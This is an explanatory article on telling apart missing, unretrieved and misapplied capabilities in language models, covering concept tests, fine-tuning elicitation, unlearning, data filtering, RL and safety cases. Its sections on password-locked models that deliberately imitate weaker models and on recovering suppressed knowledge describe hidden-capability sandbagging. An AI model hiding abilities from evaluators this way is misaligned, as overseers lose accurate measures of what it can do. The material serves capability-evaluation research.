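Doubling the error rate assumes that a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it guesses with even odds, it gets half of those questions wrong, so twice its error rate equals the share it guessed on. Under that assumption, the models guessed on 55% of the examples. But a model with a boundary error is consistently wrong about certain examples, and the plain error rate of 28% describes it better. The study hadn't established which kind of error the models made.

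### What the three tasks measure

The results for separate subjects suggest that the tasks detect different errors. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples but failed 63% of the time when it had to generate one. It seems to have been able to recognize roughly which cases fit the concepts. Some of the generation tasks were laborious, such as writing a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse.) A person who understood the idea could get this wrong, especially without checking the result. The model's failures may well be slips, or failures to meet the additional constraints.

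Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem with psychological biases. All its generated examples passed the expert check, but it misclassified 31% of the cases. The cases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists decided by majority vote whether each post showed a given bias. A post about a secretive girlfriend is harder to judge than an example written to illustrate a bias, and some of the model's errors may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists. The psychologists were also given a definition of the bias, whereas the classification question, as quoted in the paper, includes only the concept's name.

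An evaluator could test whether the model fails to retrieve the definition while classifying by putting the model's own correct definition into the classification prompt. This adds no new knowledge, since the model wrote the definition. If the errors disappeared, the model had failed to retrieve the full definition when classifying. If they remained and were the same each time, it would be more likely that the model draws the concept's boundary in the wrong place.

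The study also lacks a measured comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues call the pattern in one example "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", and support this with examples of mistakes that they think people wouldn't make. The LessWrong author replies that students do memorise definitions without being able to use them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that gives one but fails to apply it hasn't shown a distinctly non-human misunderstanding. The LessWrong author still doubts that people would be wrong as often as the models were, which seems plausible but is untested.

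Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they required a correct definition and several correct classifications before crediting a model with the keystone. They then checked whether the model answered all ten further questions correctly, and found only modest gains from the longer keystones. But this test is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only 35% of the time.

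### Does a definition show possession?

A correct definition shows that a model can state the concept, which is a different capability from applying it. Many documents define "haiku", and a model could reproduce a definition without being able to count syllables. Showing that it can use the concept therefore requires the classification, generation and editing tasks.

A model can also do badly on definitions because it knows a concept well. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models noticed faults in falsified definitions, and found 69 that no model caught. One defined "conversational" without saying who takes part in the interaction, so it also covered two computer systems exchanging messages.

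Claude Opus 4.6 accepted another incomplete definition, this one of a method for managing computer memory. In its reasoning, it wrote that pages move into main memory "only when they are referenced". It had retrieved this condition but didn't notice that the definition left it out. The study also found 78 cases in which both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. The study's explanation is that models with broad knowledge fill in the gaps. An evaluator who used such a test to measure knowledge of the terms would have underrated Opus.

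### Models that contradict themselves

A model that applies a concept wrongly might have a stable but mistaken idea of it, or might use it inconsistently. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each of its own examples was a true instance. The *incoherence* score is the share of answers that didn't match the example's original label, again doubled so that 1 means chance.

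The average score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves on about 11% of their examples. GPT-4o did so on 32% and o3-mini on only 1.5%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, slightly more often than chance. These contradictions can't come from a single, stable misunderstanding. But a low score doesn't show that a model is right, because a model that had wrongly learned that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern could write and recognise them that way without contradicting itself.

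A second, automated test gave much worse results. After a model correctly answered a standard benchmark question, it wrote and answered five related questions. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error, then graded the answers without being told which ones had been altered. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, and o3-mini's differed 33% of the time.

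o3-mini does very well on the first test and very badly on the second, a gap questioned in the LessWrong post. One likely reason is that the second test also requires a model to plant a subtle mistake and later detect it, which is harder than recognising a slant rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on potemkins, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. But the test can also overcount them. If a model tries to introduce an error and fails, the altered answer is still correct, and a grader that accepts it is marked wrong.

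All the models in the study are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the 32-concept test on models from 2026. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) also compares what a model generates with how the model evaluates it. It has the model decide whether a benchmark question relies on a concept and then name that concept, rather than using a fixed list.

The closest evidence on recent models comes from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), in which models had to work out the rules of invented physics, restate them in a usable form, and make predictions. They passed every stage in only six of 15 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of its five trials because it dropped or distorted a rule in the restatement after stating it correctly one stage earlier. It still passed the prediction stage in both trials, so the faulty restatement doesn't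 show that it couldn't use the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually went wrong earlier, when it first stated the rules. GPT-5.5 passed the first three stages in all five trials but failed later in three. With five trials per model, these differences could easily change, but they show why it helps to score the stages separately.

### A belief the model doesn't use

A model may also work out what it needs for a question and then not use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who lack some piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The dataset includes only stories that all three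 human annotators approved.

Models nearly always answered that Mary didn't know about the mould, but they often predicted that she would report it, and even more often judged it unreasonable for her to pay. In one experiment, the prompts for the prediction and the judgement included the question about what Mary knew and the model's own answer to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without this reminder.

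| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Behaviour, with reminder | Judgement | Judgement, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

The failures to predict behaviour look mostly like failures of retrieval. All the information about the story in the reminder came from the model itself, yet the reminder closed almost the whole gap for Claude and more than two-thirds of it for the other two models. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect and slightly lowered GPT-4o's score. As with the general hints on the ladder, the models needed something more specific.

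Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably supply the missing belief either. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o produced a long chain of reasoning in which the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake was there, would keep away, but the chain didn't address whether the neighbour could know.

Wrong answers to the judgement questions are harder to diagnose. With the reminder, Claude answered most of these questions correctly, but the other two models still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The prompt gave them the relevant belief, but they still judged the action by facts the character didn't have. This could be a boundary error about what makes an action reasonable. The wording may also be at fault, because "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy chips?" Adding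 "given what Mary knew" would remove the ambiguity, but it would also give the models another cue.

The high scores on the awareness question are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8%, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%, so the 1B model probably leaned towards "no". A larger model may well have understood the stories, but to confirm this, an evaluator would need matching stories in which the character does know, for instance because Mary opens the can first. These stories would also test the reminder, since a model that uses the character's belief should change its prediction when that belief changes.

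The gap persisted in later models. GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a revision, scored 98.5% on awareness, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement. Giving o1 more reasoning effort raised its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%. Gu and colleagues conclude that no simple intervention reliably supplies the missing ability across the models. That is fair as a general statement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did have the ability on the behaviour questions, by the definition used here, because a prompt built from its own answer was enough to elicit it.

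The same method could work for technical tasks. An evaluator can have a model write and answer questions about the concepts in a difficult text, then attempt the original task with its answers in the prompt. If the model does better, and an equally long set of questions about another subject doesn't help as much, that would suggest the model had knowledge it hadn't used.

### From the right reasoning to the wrong action

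In *SimpleToM*, models often left the key belief out of their reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly and then acted against its reasoning. The model, Gemma 2 27B, played a *multi-armed bandit*, a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons whose average rewards differ and are unknown to the player. A player who always presses the best button found so far may never discover a better one.

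A standard strategy, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each button a value equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus. The bonus is larger the less often the player has tried the button, and the player presses the button with the highest value. The researchers asked Gemma to write out this method, calculate the values at each step and act on them, in 64 games of 50 steps each. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the button with the highest value.

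By this measure, 87% of Gemma's reasoning was correct. When its reasoning was correct, it still chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) and the one UCB recommended only 21% of the time. Gemma had retrieved the concept and done the calculation correctly, so the failure came in the last step, choosing a button. Random error is a poor explanation, because most of the wrong choices were the best button already tried.

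Gemma's choices were not necessarily bad. In separate games with 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward over 50 steps than UCB, which the researchers attribute to the games being short. With few steps left, trying new buttons may not increase the total reward. So the experiment is better evidence that Gemma didn't follow the instruction to act on its own reasoning than that it played badly.

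In some games, the agent had to try every button first, and Gemma 2 27B then came close to UCB's results. It could evidently choose well between buttons it had information about, but had difficulty choosing untried ones. To narrow down the cause, evaluators could put Gemma's own calculated values into a new conversation and ask only which button has the highest. If it answered correctly but still pressed a different button in the game, the problem would lie in turning the answer into an action.

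Gemma 2 is a fairly small model from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues call for research on larger ones. In newer models, the gap between knowing and doing may be smaller, or may appear only in more complicated tasks.

### Splitting 722 failures to act

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) found such a gap in systems that remember a user's preferences. For example, after a user mentions a pollen allergy in one conversation, the system must later say whether the user has any seasonal allergies (the "Know" test) and suggest a location and packing list for a spring picnic (the "Act" test). The two tests run in separate sessions so the first can't serve as a reminder for the second. Among 16 systems tested on 1,000 preferences, the best performer, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

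To find the causes, Feng and colleagues took 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, combined with a program called Mem0, had passed the Know test and failed the Act test. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, stores them and searches for relevant ones when a new request arrives. The researchers retried each case with the original piece of conversation in the prompt. If the system now acted on the preference, they called the original error a *retrieval failure*. If it didn't, they stated the preference outright, for example that the user has a pollen allergy. They called the error a *comprehension failure* if the system then acted on the preference and an *application failure* if it still didn't.

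| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied it through behaviour | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

So only about one in six of these failures to act came from failing to apply a preference that the prompt stated plainly. When users had stated a preference directly, the system most often failed to retrieve it, even though it had found it in the Know test. A stored note about pollen closely resembles a question about allergies but not a request for a picnic plan. "Retrieval" here means Mem0's search, not recall from the model's weights, but both depend on the question in a similar way.

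The model with the "comprehension failure" may have understood the allergy from the conversation but not recognized that it was relevant to the picnic. Stating that one preference on its own tells the model both what the user prefers and that the preference matters for the picnic. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by listing the allergy among ten unrelated preferences. If the model still acted on the allergy, it could judge relevance for itself, and poor comprehension would be the better explanation for the earlier failure.

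Some cases may also have passed on the retry by chance, which a control with an irrelevant piece of conversation would reveal. The scoring could cause the opposite error, counting a sensible answer as an application failure, because an answer passed only if it took better account of the preference than one from the same model without memory. If the model without memory happened to suggest an indoor picnic, a sensible answer from the full system might not count as better.

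## Can further training show whether a capability was already there?

Prompts, cues and probes leave a model's weights unchanged. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can also train it on some examples of the task and see how quickly it improves. Model B, which has the base-rate rule but doesn't use it on plain questions, might need only a few solved disease problems to start using it. Model A would have to learn the rule from the examples, which should take longer. So a model that reaches full performance after a little training probably had the ability already, while one that needs a lot of training probably learned it during that training.

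But no particular number of examples separates the two cases. A model could learn a simple new rule, such as adding 12% overhead to a cost, from a single example, while a well-hidden ability might take hundreds of examples to bring out. The evaluator can learn more by giving the same training to a similar model known to lack the ability. If that model stays bad at the task, the training wasn't enough to teach the task. She can also test both models on problems that the training examples don't help to solve. Studying the dates of 50 battles doesn't teach someone the dates of 50 others, so if a model improves on dates it wasn't trained on, it must have known them before.

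### Counting bits instead of examples

The number of examples is a crude measure of training, because examples differ in how much they could teach. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring in bits how much a model absorbs from its training data. Before the model trains on example i, we record how surprising it finds the right answer:

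ℓᵢ = −log₂ P(right answer to example i)

An answer to which the model gives a probability of 25% costs 2 bits, and one to which it gives 93% costs about 0.1. After training, we measure the average cost L of answers to new questions of the same kind. The excess description length is the total amount by which the training answers cost more than that:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.1. One gets there after four examples, so its EDL is 4 × 1.9 = 7.6 bits. The other improves steadily over 400 examples, averaging 1.05 bits per answer, so its EDL is 400 × 0.95 = 380 bits. The two models are equally accurate before training and equally accurate after it, but the second had to learn 50 times as much from the examples.

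A large EDL suggests that training taught the model something new, while a small one suggests that it mostly brought out something the model already had. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that one example can settle many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, so the measure doesn't remove the ambiguity about simple rules. Some of the early improvement can also come from learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues leave experiments on real models to a companion paper, so evaluators still need cases where they know whether the ability was already there.

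### Abilities hidden behind a password

The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are such cases. They date from 2024, and most have about 7 billion parameters, so they show how well the measurement method works, not what current models can do. The researchers trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, the model looked incompetent, but the researchers could use the password to check what it could really do. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning, without the password.

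The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice task needed a few hundred. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the right choice among four equally likely options carries only 2 bits of information, whereas a working program contains hundreds of words and symbols that the model can learn from.

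The experiment also includes a comparison with a model that lacked the ability. To produce the weak answers for the programming task, Greenblatt and colleagues had fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one on a tenth of the problems, about 380 programs. Pythia-1B still programmed poorly. The locked model recovered most of its skill from one program, which it could hardly have done if it had been learning to program from scratch. The comparison is rough because the locked model is larger, and a larger model may also learn faster.

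Fine-tuning password-locked models on demonstrations from one part of a task usually restored performance on the rest. After 512 examples from one area of mathematics, the models did as well on the other areas as if they had trained on all of them. Transfer between MMLU subjects was more uneven. Training on programming could unlock mathematics, and vice versa, even when the two had different passwords. But examples from subjects that had never been locked did little to unlock those that had. So the training has to include at least one locked ability, and an evaluator who fine-tunes a model only on harmless topics close to the one she suspects could easily miss the hidden ability.

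Training on poor demonstrations recovered much less of the hidden capability. Locked models trained on answers from an older model, Llama 7B, became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many answers they were trained on. On code explanations, a large gap remained even after training on the reference answers. The gap closed when the answers came from the strong model that the locked model already imitated when given the password, so the reference answers were probably correct but hard for the locked model to imitate.

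Natural failures to retrieve an ability may be harder to reverse than these artificial ones. The researchers had trained the models to be good at exactly the tasks they later tested, and had created the lock by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. To check whether the use of fine-tuning mattered, they also trained very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Later work on ordinary models agrees with the main result. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to suppress abilities after a model's main training, and reports that the best methods withstood at most dozens or hundreds of fine-tuning examples.

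### Forgotten or only hidden?

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called *unlearning*. Afterwards the model answers questions on the subject badly, either because the knowledge is gone or because the model no longer retrieves it. To tell which, earlier researchers measured how much training the model needed to relearn the material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this measure has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how much training the model would need if the facts were gone.

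Deeb and Roger use a strict definition of removal, under which unlearning has removed a fact only if the model's weights no longer depend on which answer was correct. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that year instead, and its weights before unlearning would be different. Formally, the mutual information I(θ′; Y) between the weights after unlearning, θ′, and the answer, Y, must be zero, which means that the weights reveal nothing about the answer. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so they devised a test that approximates it.

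The researchers chose facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts, four-fifths of the total, and tested it on the rest. The retraining data contained no information about the test facts, so any the model had recovered must still have been in its weights. To check that the training leaked nothing, they repeated the procedure with invented people's birth years and a model that had never seen them. That model scored at most 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

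Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training. After retraining, the unlearned models' accuracy on the test facts was at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 53%, but a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is already 42% of the original's score. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model in this example would still have kept most of its knowledge, about 79%.

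The test can also give the opposite result. For invented birth years that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% after two of the three methods, which could be little more than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to erase. Results from experiments that use invented facts to study what models forget may therefore not apply to what a model learned from its main training data.

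Low recovery still wouldn't prove that a fact was gone, because the test relies on training with some facts to undo whatever hides the others. Deeb and Roger made this harder in one model by hiding some invented birth years and leaving others from the same list accessible. They knew the hidden years were still stored because they had frozen the layers that learned them. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden years from 35% to 83%. But if a separate mechanism hid each fact, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest. The method is also hard to use for skills, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into two halves so that learning one doesn't help with the other.

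### Models that never read about the subject

O'Brien and colleagues created a kind of model the relearning tests had lacked, one that is missing the knowledge because it was never in the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. Their strongest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They then tested the models on public biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer on its own, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse.

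The researchers then trained the models further on up to 305 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained more resistant to acquiring the knowledge than models with safeguards added after training in all comparisons but one. They describe the advantage as more than tenfold, since others had been able to undo safeguards of the second kind within several hundred steps. (They also say that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount of training in absolute terms.)

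The researchers also trained the models on general text unrelated to the subject. Models with a safeguard added afterwards quickly regained their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models didn't improve. The first group can't have learned the missing facts from this text, because the filtered models would have learned them too. They must have kept the knowledge, and the safeguard had only made it inaccessible.

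The filtered models also behaved as the ladder of help predicts for absent knowledge. They did well on 1,000 questions that O'Brien and colleagues generated from research abstracts once the prompt included the abstract with the answer. They could apply the knowledge when given it but had learned little of it themselves.

A higher score after training still may not reflect recovered or newly learned knowledge. Picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, and the unfiltered model, which O'Brien and colleagues trained only until it passed 50%, was not far above that. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added the format without alternatives. Even so, scores often went up when they trained filtered models on deliberately false text about the subject. False statements can't teach correct facts, so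 they suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. An evaluator who sees an improvement after fine-tuning should therefore also train the model on a version of the text with the facts changed, much as Tian and colleagues did with their false office rules.

The contrast between hidden and absent knowledge is convincing here because the same researchers trained the models on nearly the same data. However, the comparison covers only one subject and one size of model. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data.

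### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

In all these experiments, the training data contained answers, which might teach the model something. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't give the model answers to learn from. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many of the models that reason at length before answering were trained this way, and the training made them much better at mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether these models learned to reason or only became more reliable at something they could already do.

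*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second view. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models were far ahead with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B as the percentage of difficult mathematics problems solved.

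| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training more than quadrupled the model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems, but the model could solve slightly fewer problems with 256 attempts at each than before training. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained one solved 19, all of which were among the 23. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed the original at every number of attempts, which suggests that it gained something from those solutions that practice alone had not provided.

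Luck doesn't explain the original model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one solution that was sound throughout for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never works.

Some of their claims go further than their data. They write that the original models overtake the trained ones on every benchmark, but on an easier set of 500 problems, with 256 attempts per problem, the model trained for 150 steps solved 97.2% and the original solved 96.2%. They also conclude that the trained model's lines of reasoning were all available to the original, partly because the original gave them a high probability, but they measured this on only two problems.

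The same improvement can look like greater reliability or a new ability, depending on how many steps the problems take. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 99%. On a 100-step problem, the original model succeeds 0.6% of the time and the trained model 37%. The original has a 78% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so it seems to have had the ability before training. On a 300-step problem, the trained model succeeds about 5% of the time, while the original would need nearly five million attempts on average to succeed once. Training then seems to have created a new ability, though it only made each step more reliable.

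Several groups have replied that Yue and colleagues trained for too short a time or on the wrong problems. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU hours on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Its success rate rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on the puzzles. This shows that gains can continue well beyond a short run. But these are success rates for single attempts, and Yue and colleagues also found that those rates improved, so the results don't answer their objection.

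Better evidence comes from tasks that the original model almost never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used such tasks in programming. After reinforcement learning, the models solved variants of the tasks and could combine skills they had practised separately, but they still solved almost no problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same limit in mathematics, where the models, unlike those in programming, had trouble combining skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes this difference to its programming tasks, in which skills can be combined by joining pieces of code instead of inventing new steps of reasoning.

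Other researchers have controlled what the model knows before further training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models individual functions such as f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 512 attempts per problem. The first had learned the component skills separately, and its original version couldn't match the trained version even with more attempts. The second had already trained on the combined task, and its original version matched the trained version within 32 attempts. So the same reinforcement learning added an ability to the first model but only made the second more reliable.

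Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the solutions instead of counting successes. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The structure of each expression can be drawn as a tree. After reinforcement learning, the models handled problems with more numbers than those in training and used trees that hadn't appeared in training. This is hard to explain if reinforcement learning only made old solutions more frequent.

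On this evidence, reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has in new ways, but there is much less sign that it can produce skills with no existing components to build on. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also describes it as unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way. These results do not establish a limit for today's largest models, since the longest controlled run in Yue and colleagues' table lasted 450 steps. If a model becomes good at a task through reinforcement learning, an evaluator can infer that it probably had the component skills beforehand, though it may not have been able to do the whole task.

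### When training fails to bring the ability out

If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a task and it still does badly, the model may lack the ability, or the training may not have been good enough. How much she can infer from the failure depends on how often the same training would succeed with a model that had the ability. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the model has the ability or lacks it, and that the model couldn't learn it from scratch through this training. If good demonstrations would bring out a hidden ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 9%. If she has only poor demonstrations, which would work 30% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 41%.

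Good demonstrations are hardest to get for the abilities that evaluators most want to rule out. If a model could do something better than any human expert, the experts' examples would be like the answers from Llama 7B, and the model might learn to imitate them instead of performing as well as it can. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about tests in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A poor result could mean that Claude 3 had reached its limit or that it was copying the weaker model.

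Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it needs some successful attempts to reward and a reliable way to recognise them. When Greenblatt and colleagues used it on their locked models, they recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. They recovered much less in mathematics, where the locked models were imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved a problem, so training had few successes to reinforce. Without the password results, an observer could have concluded that these models were bad at mathematics.

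When training fails to bring out an ability, an evaluator can estimate how strongly this suggests the ability is absent by testing her method on a model with a known hidden ability. She would make a similar model hide its ability at a similar task, train it with demonstrations as poor as the ones she has, and measure how much of its performance returns. If most of it does, a failure with the real model is reasonable evidence of absence, though a naturally hidden ability may be harder to bring out than a deliberately hidden one. If little returns, the failure is almost no evidence either way.

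## What does each diagnosis imply for judgements about safety?

The same test result can have opposite implications for safety depending on whether the capability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, or protective, such as noticing that a user's plan would injure someone. The invented model answered 80 of 200 questions correctly without help and 150 when the prompt stated the relevant concept. If the questions tested a dangerous skill, an evaluator should worry about the score of 150, because a determined user can supply the concepts. If they tested whether the model warns users of hazards, only the score of 80 would count, because users who haven't noticed a hazard can't remind the model of it.

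### How long a failure lasts

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only until somebody removes the cause of the failure.

If the model lacks a fact, anyone who has the fact can put it in the prompt, and a model with a search tool may find it on its own. A short document was often enough for the private office tasks that Tian and colleagues set. A failed test is therefore reassuring only while the missing fact stays hard to find. The office rules could stay hard to find for a long time, because they are arbitrary and nobody could derive them. But some of the supplied documents contained difficult algorithms, which a capable agent could in principle work out for itself. An evaluator should ask whether the missing content is secret, published or derivable, and repeat the test with search switched on.

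A missing skill is harder to supply, because a document about keeping track of a long plan doesn't make a model good at it. The model usually needs further training, by the developer or by someone else who has the weights and suitable data, though software can stand in for some skills, as a calculator does for arithmetic. If only the developer can train the model, the skill's absence may be reassuring until the next version. If the weights are public, it is reassuring only until someone trains the skill in. The developer can't withdraw a model whose weights are public, because people can copy it and pass it on, as Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

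An unretrieved capability gives the least reassurance, because a cue is enough to elicit it. An expert may supply the cue unintentionally by calling a method by its proper name. A novice may not know the name, but can copy a prompt that someone has posted. The model could therefore become useful to many more people within a day, without any change to its weights and without the developer noticing.

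Misapplication protects against a user who makes one attempt and can't tell whether the result is right. It protects much less against one who can check. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A user who can't recognise a successful attempt and picks one of the 20 at random still has only a 10% chance of success. Checking whether an attempt worked is quick for some tasks, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't, and slow for others, such as designing a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to carry out.

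Checking matters even more when a task has several steps. Suppose it has five, each with a 10% chance of success. A user who can only check the final result succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts. A user who can check every step and try each one up to 20 times has about an 88% chance of completing each step, and so about a 52% chance of completing all five, with at most 100 attempts at single steps.

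The calculation assumes that the model fails at random. A boundary error doesn't go away with repetition, because the model gets the same cases wrong every time. Suppose the 10% is an average, and the model solves half the tasks 20% of the time and the other half never. Twenty attempts at each task would then solve about 49% of the tasks instead of 88%. The evaluator can tell these situations apart by recording the success rate for each task separately. A user who understands the concept could still correct a consistent error by hand.

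### Arguing that a model can't do harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain the main types with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk, the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. This corresponds to an *inability argument*, that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even with all restrictions removed. If the robber is in jail, the jail keeps the diamond safe, as in a *control argument*, which relies on safeguards such as monitoring.

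To make an inability argument, a developer first needs a *red team*, people who look for ways to cause harm with the model. The red team lists the strategies an attacker might use, then designs *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and which any model capable of those strategies should be able to do. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. The developer must also show that the model will stay incapable for as long as people use it, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers.

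The argument needs all six claims to be true, counting the list of strategies and the choice of proxy tasks. If the developer were 90% confident in each and the doubts were independent, she could be only 53% confident in the whole argument. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is flawed, so the other 47% isn't the probability that the model is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to claims like this, though in their own template each claim is simply true or false.

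Their template covers cyberattacks. A developer begins with a *risk model*, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the model might help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string hidden in a target system. To set the pass mark, evaluators estimate or measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises without the model.

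The template recommends evaluating at least the easiest risk models, because a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is reasonable for people but less reliable for language models, which don't always find the same tasks hard as we do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had more trouble with some River Crossing puzzles for four or five pairs than with one for 100 pairs. A developer should also test some tasks that look too hard for the model.

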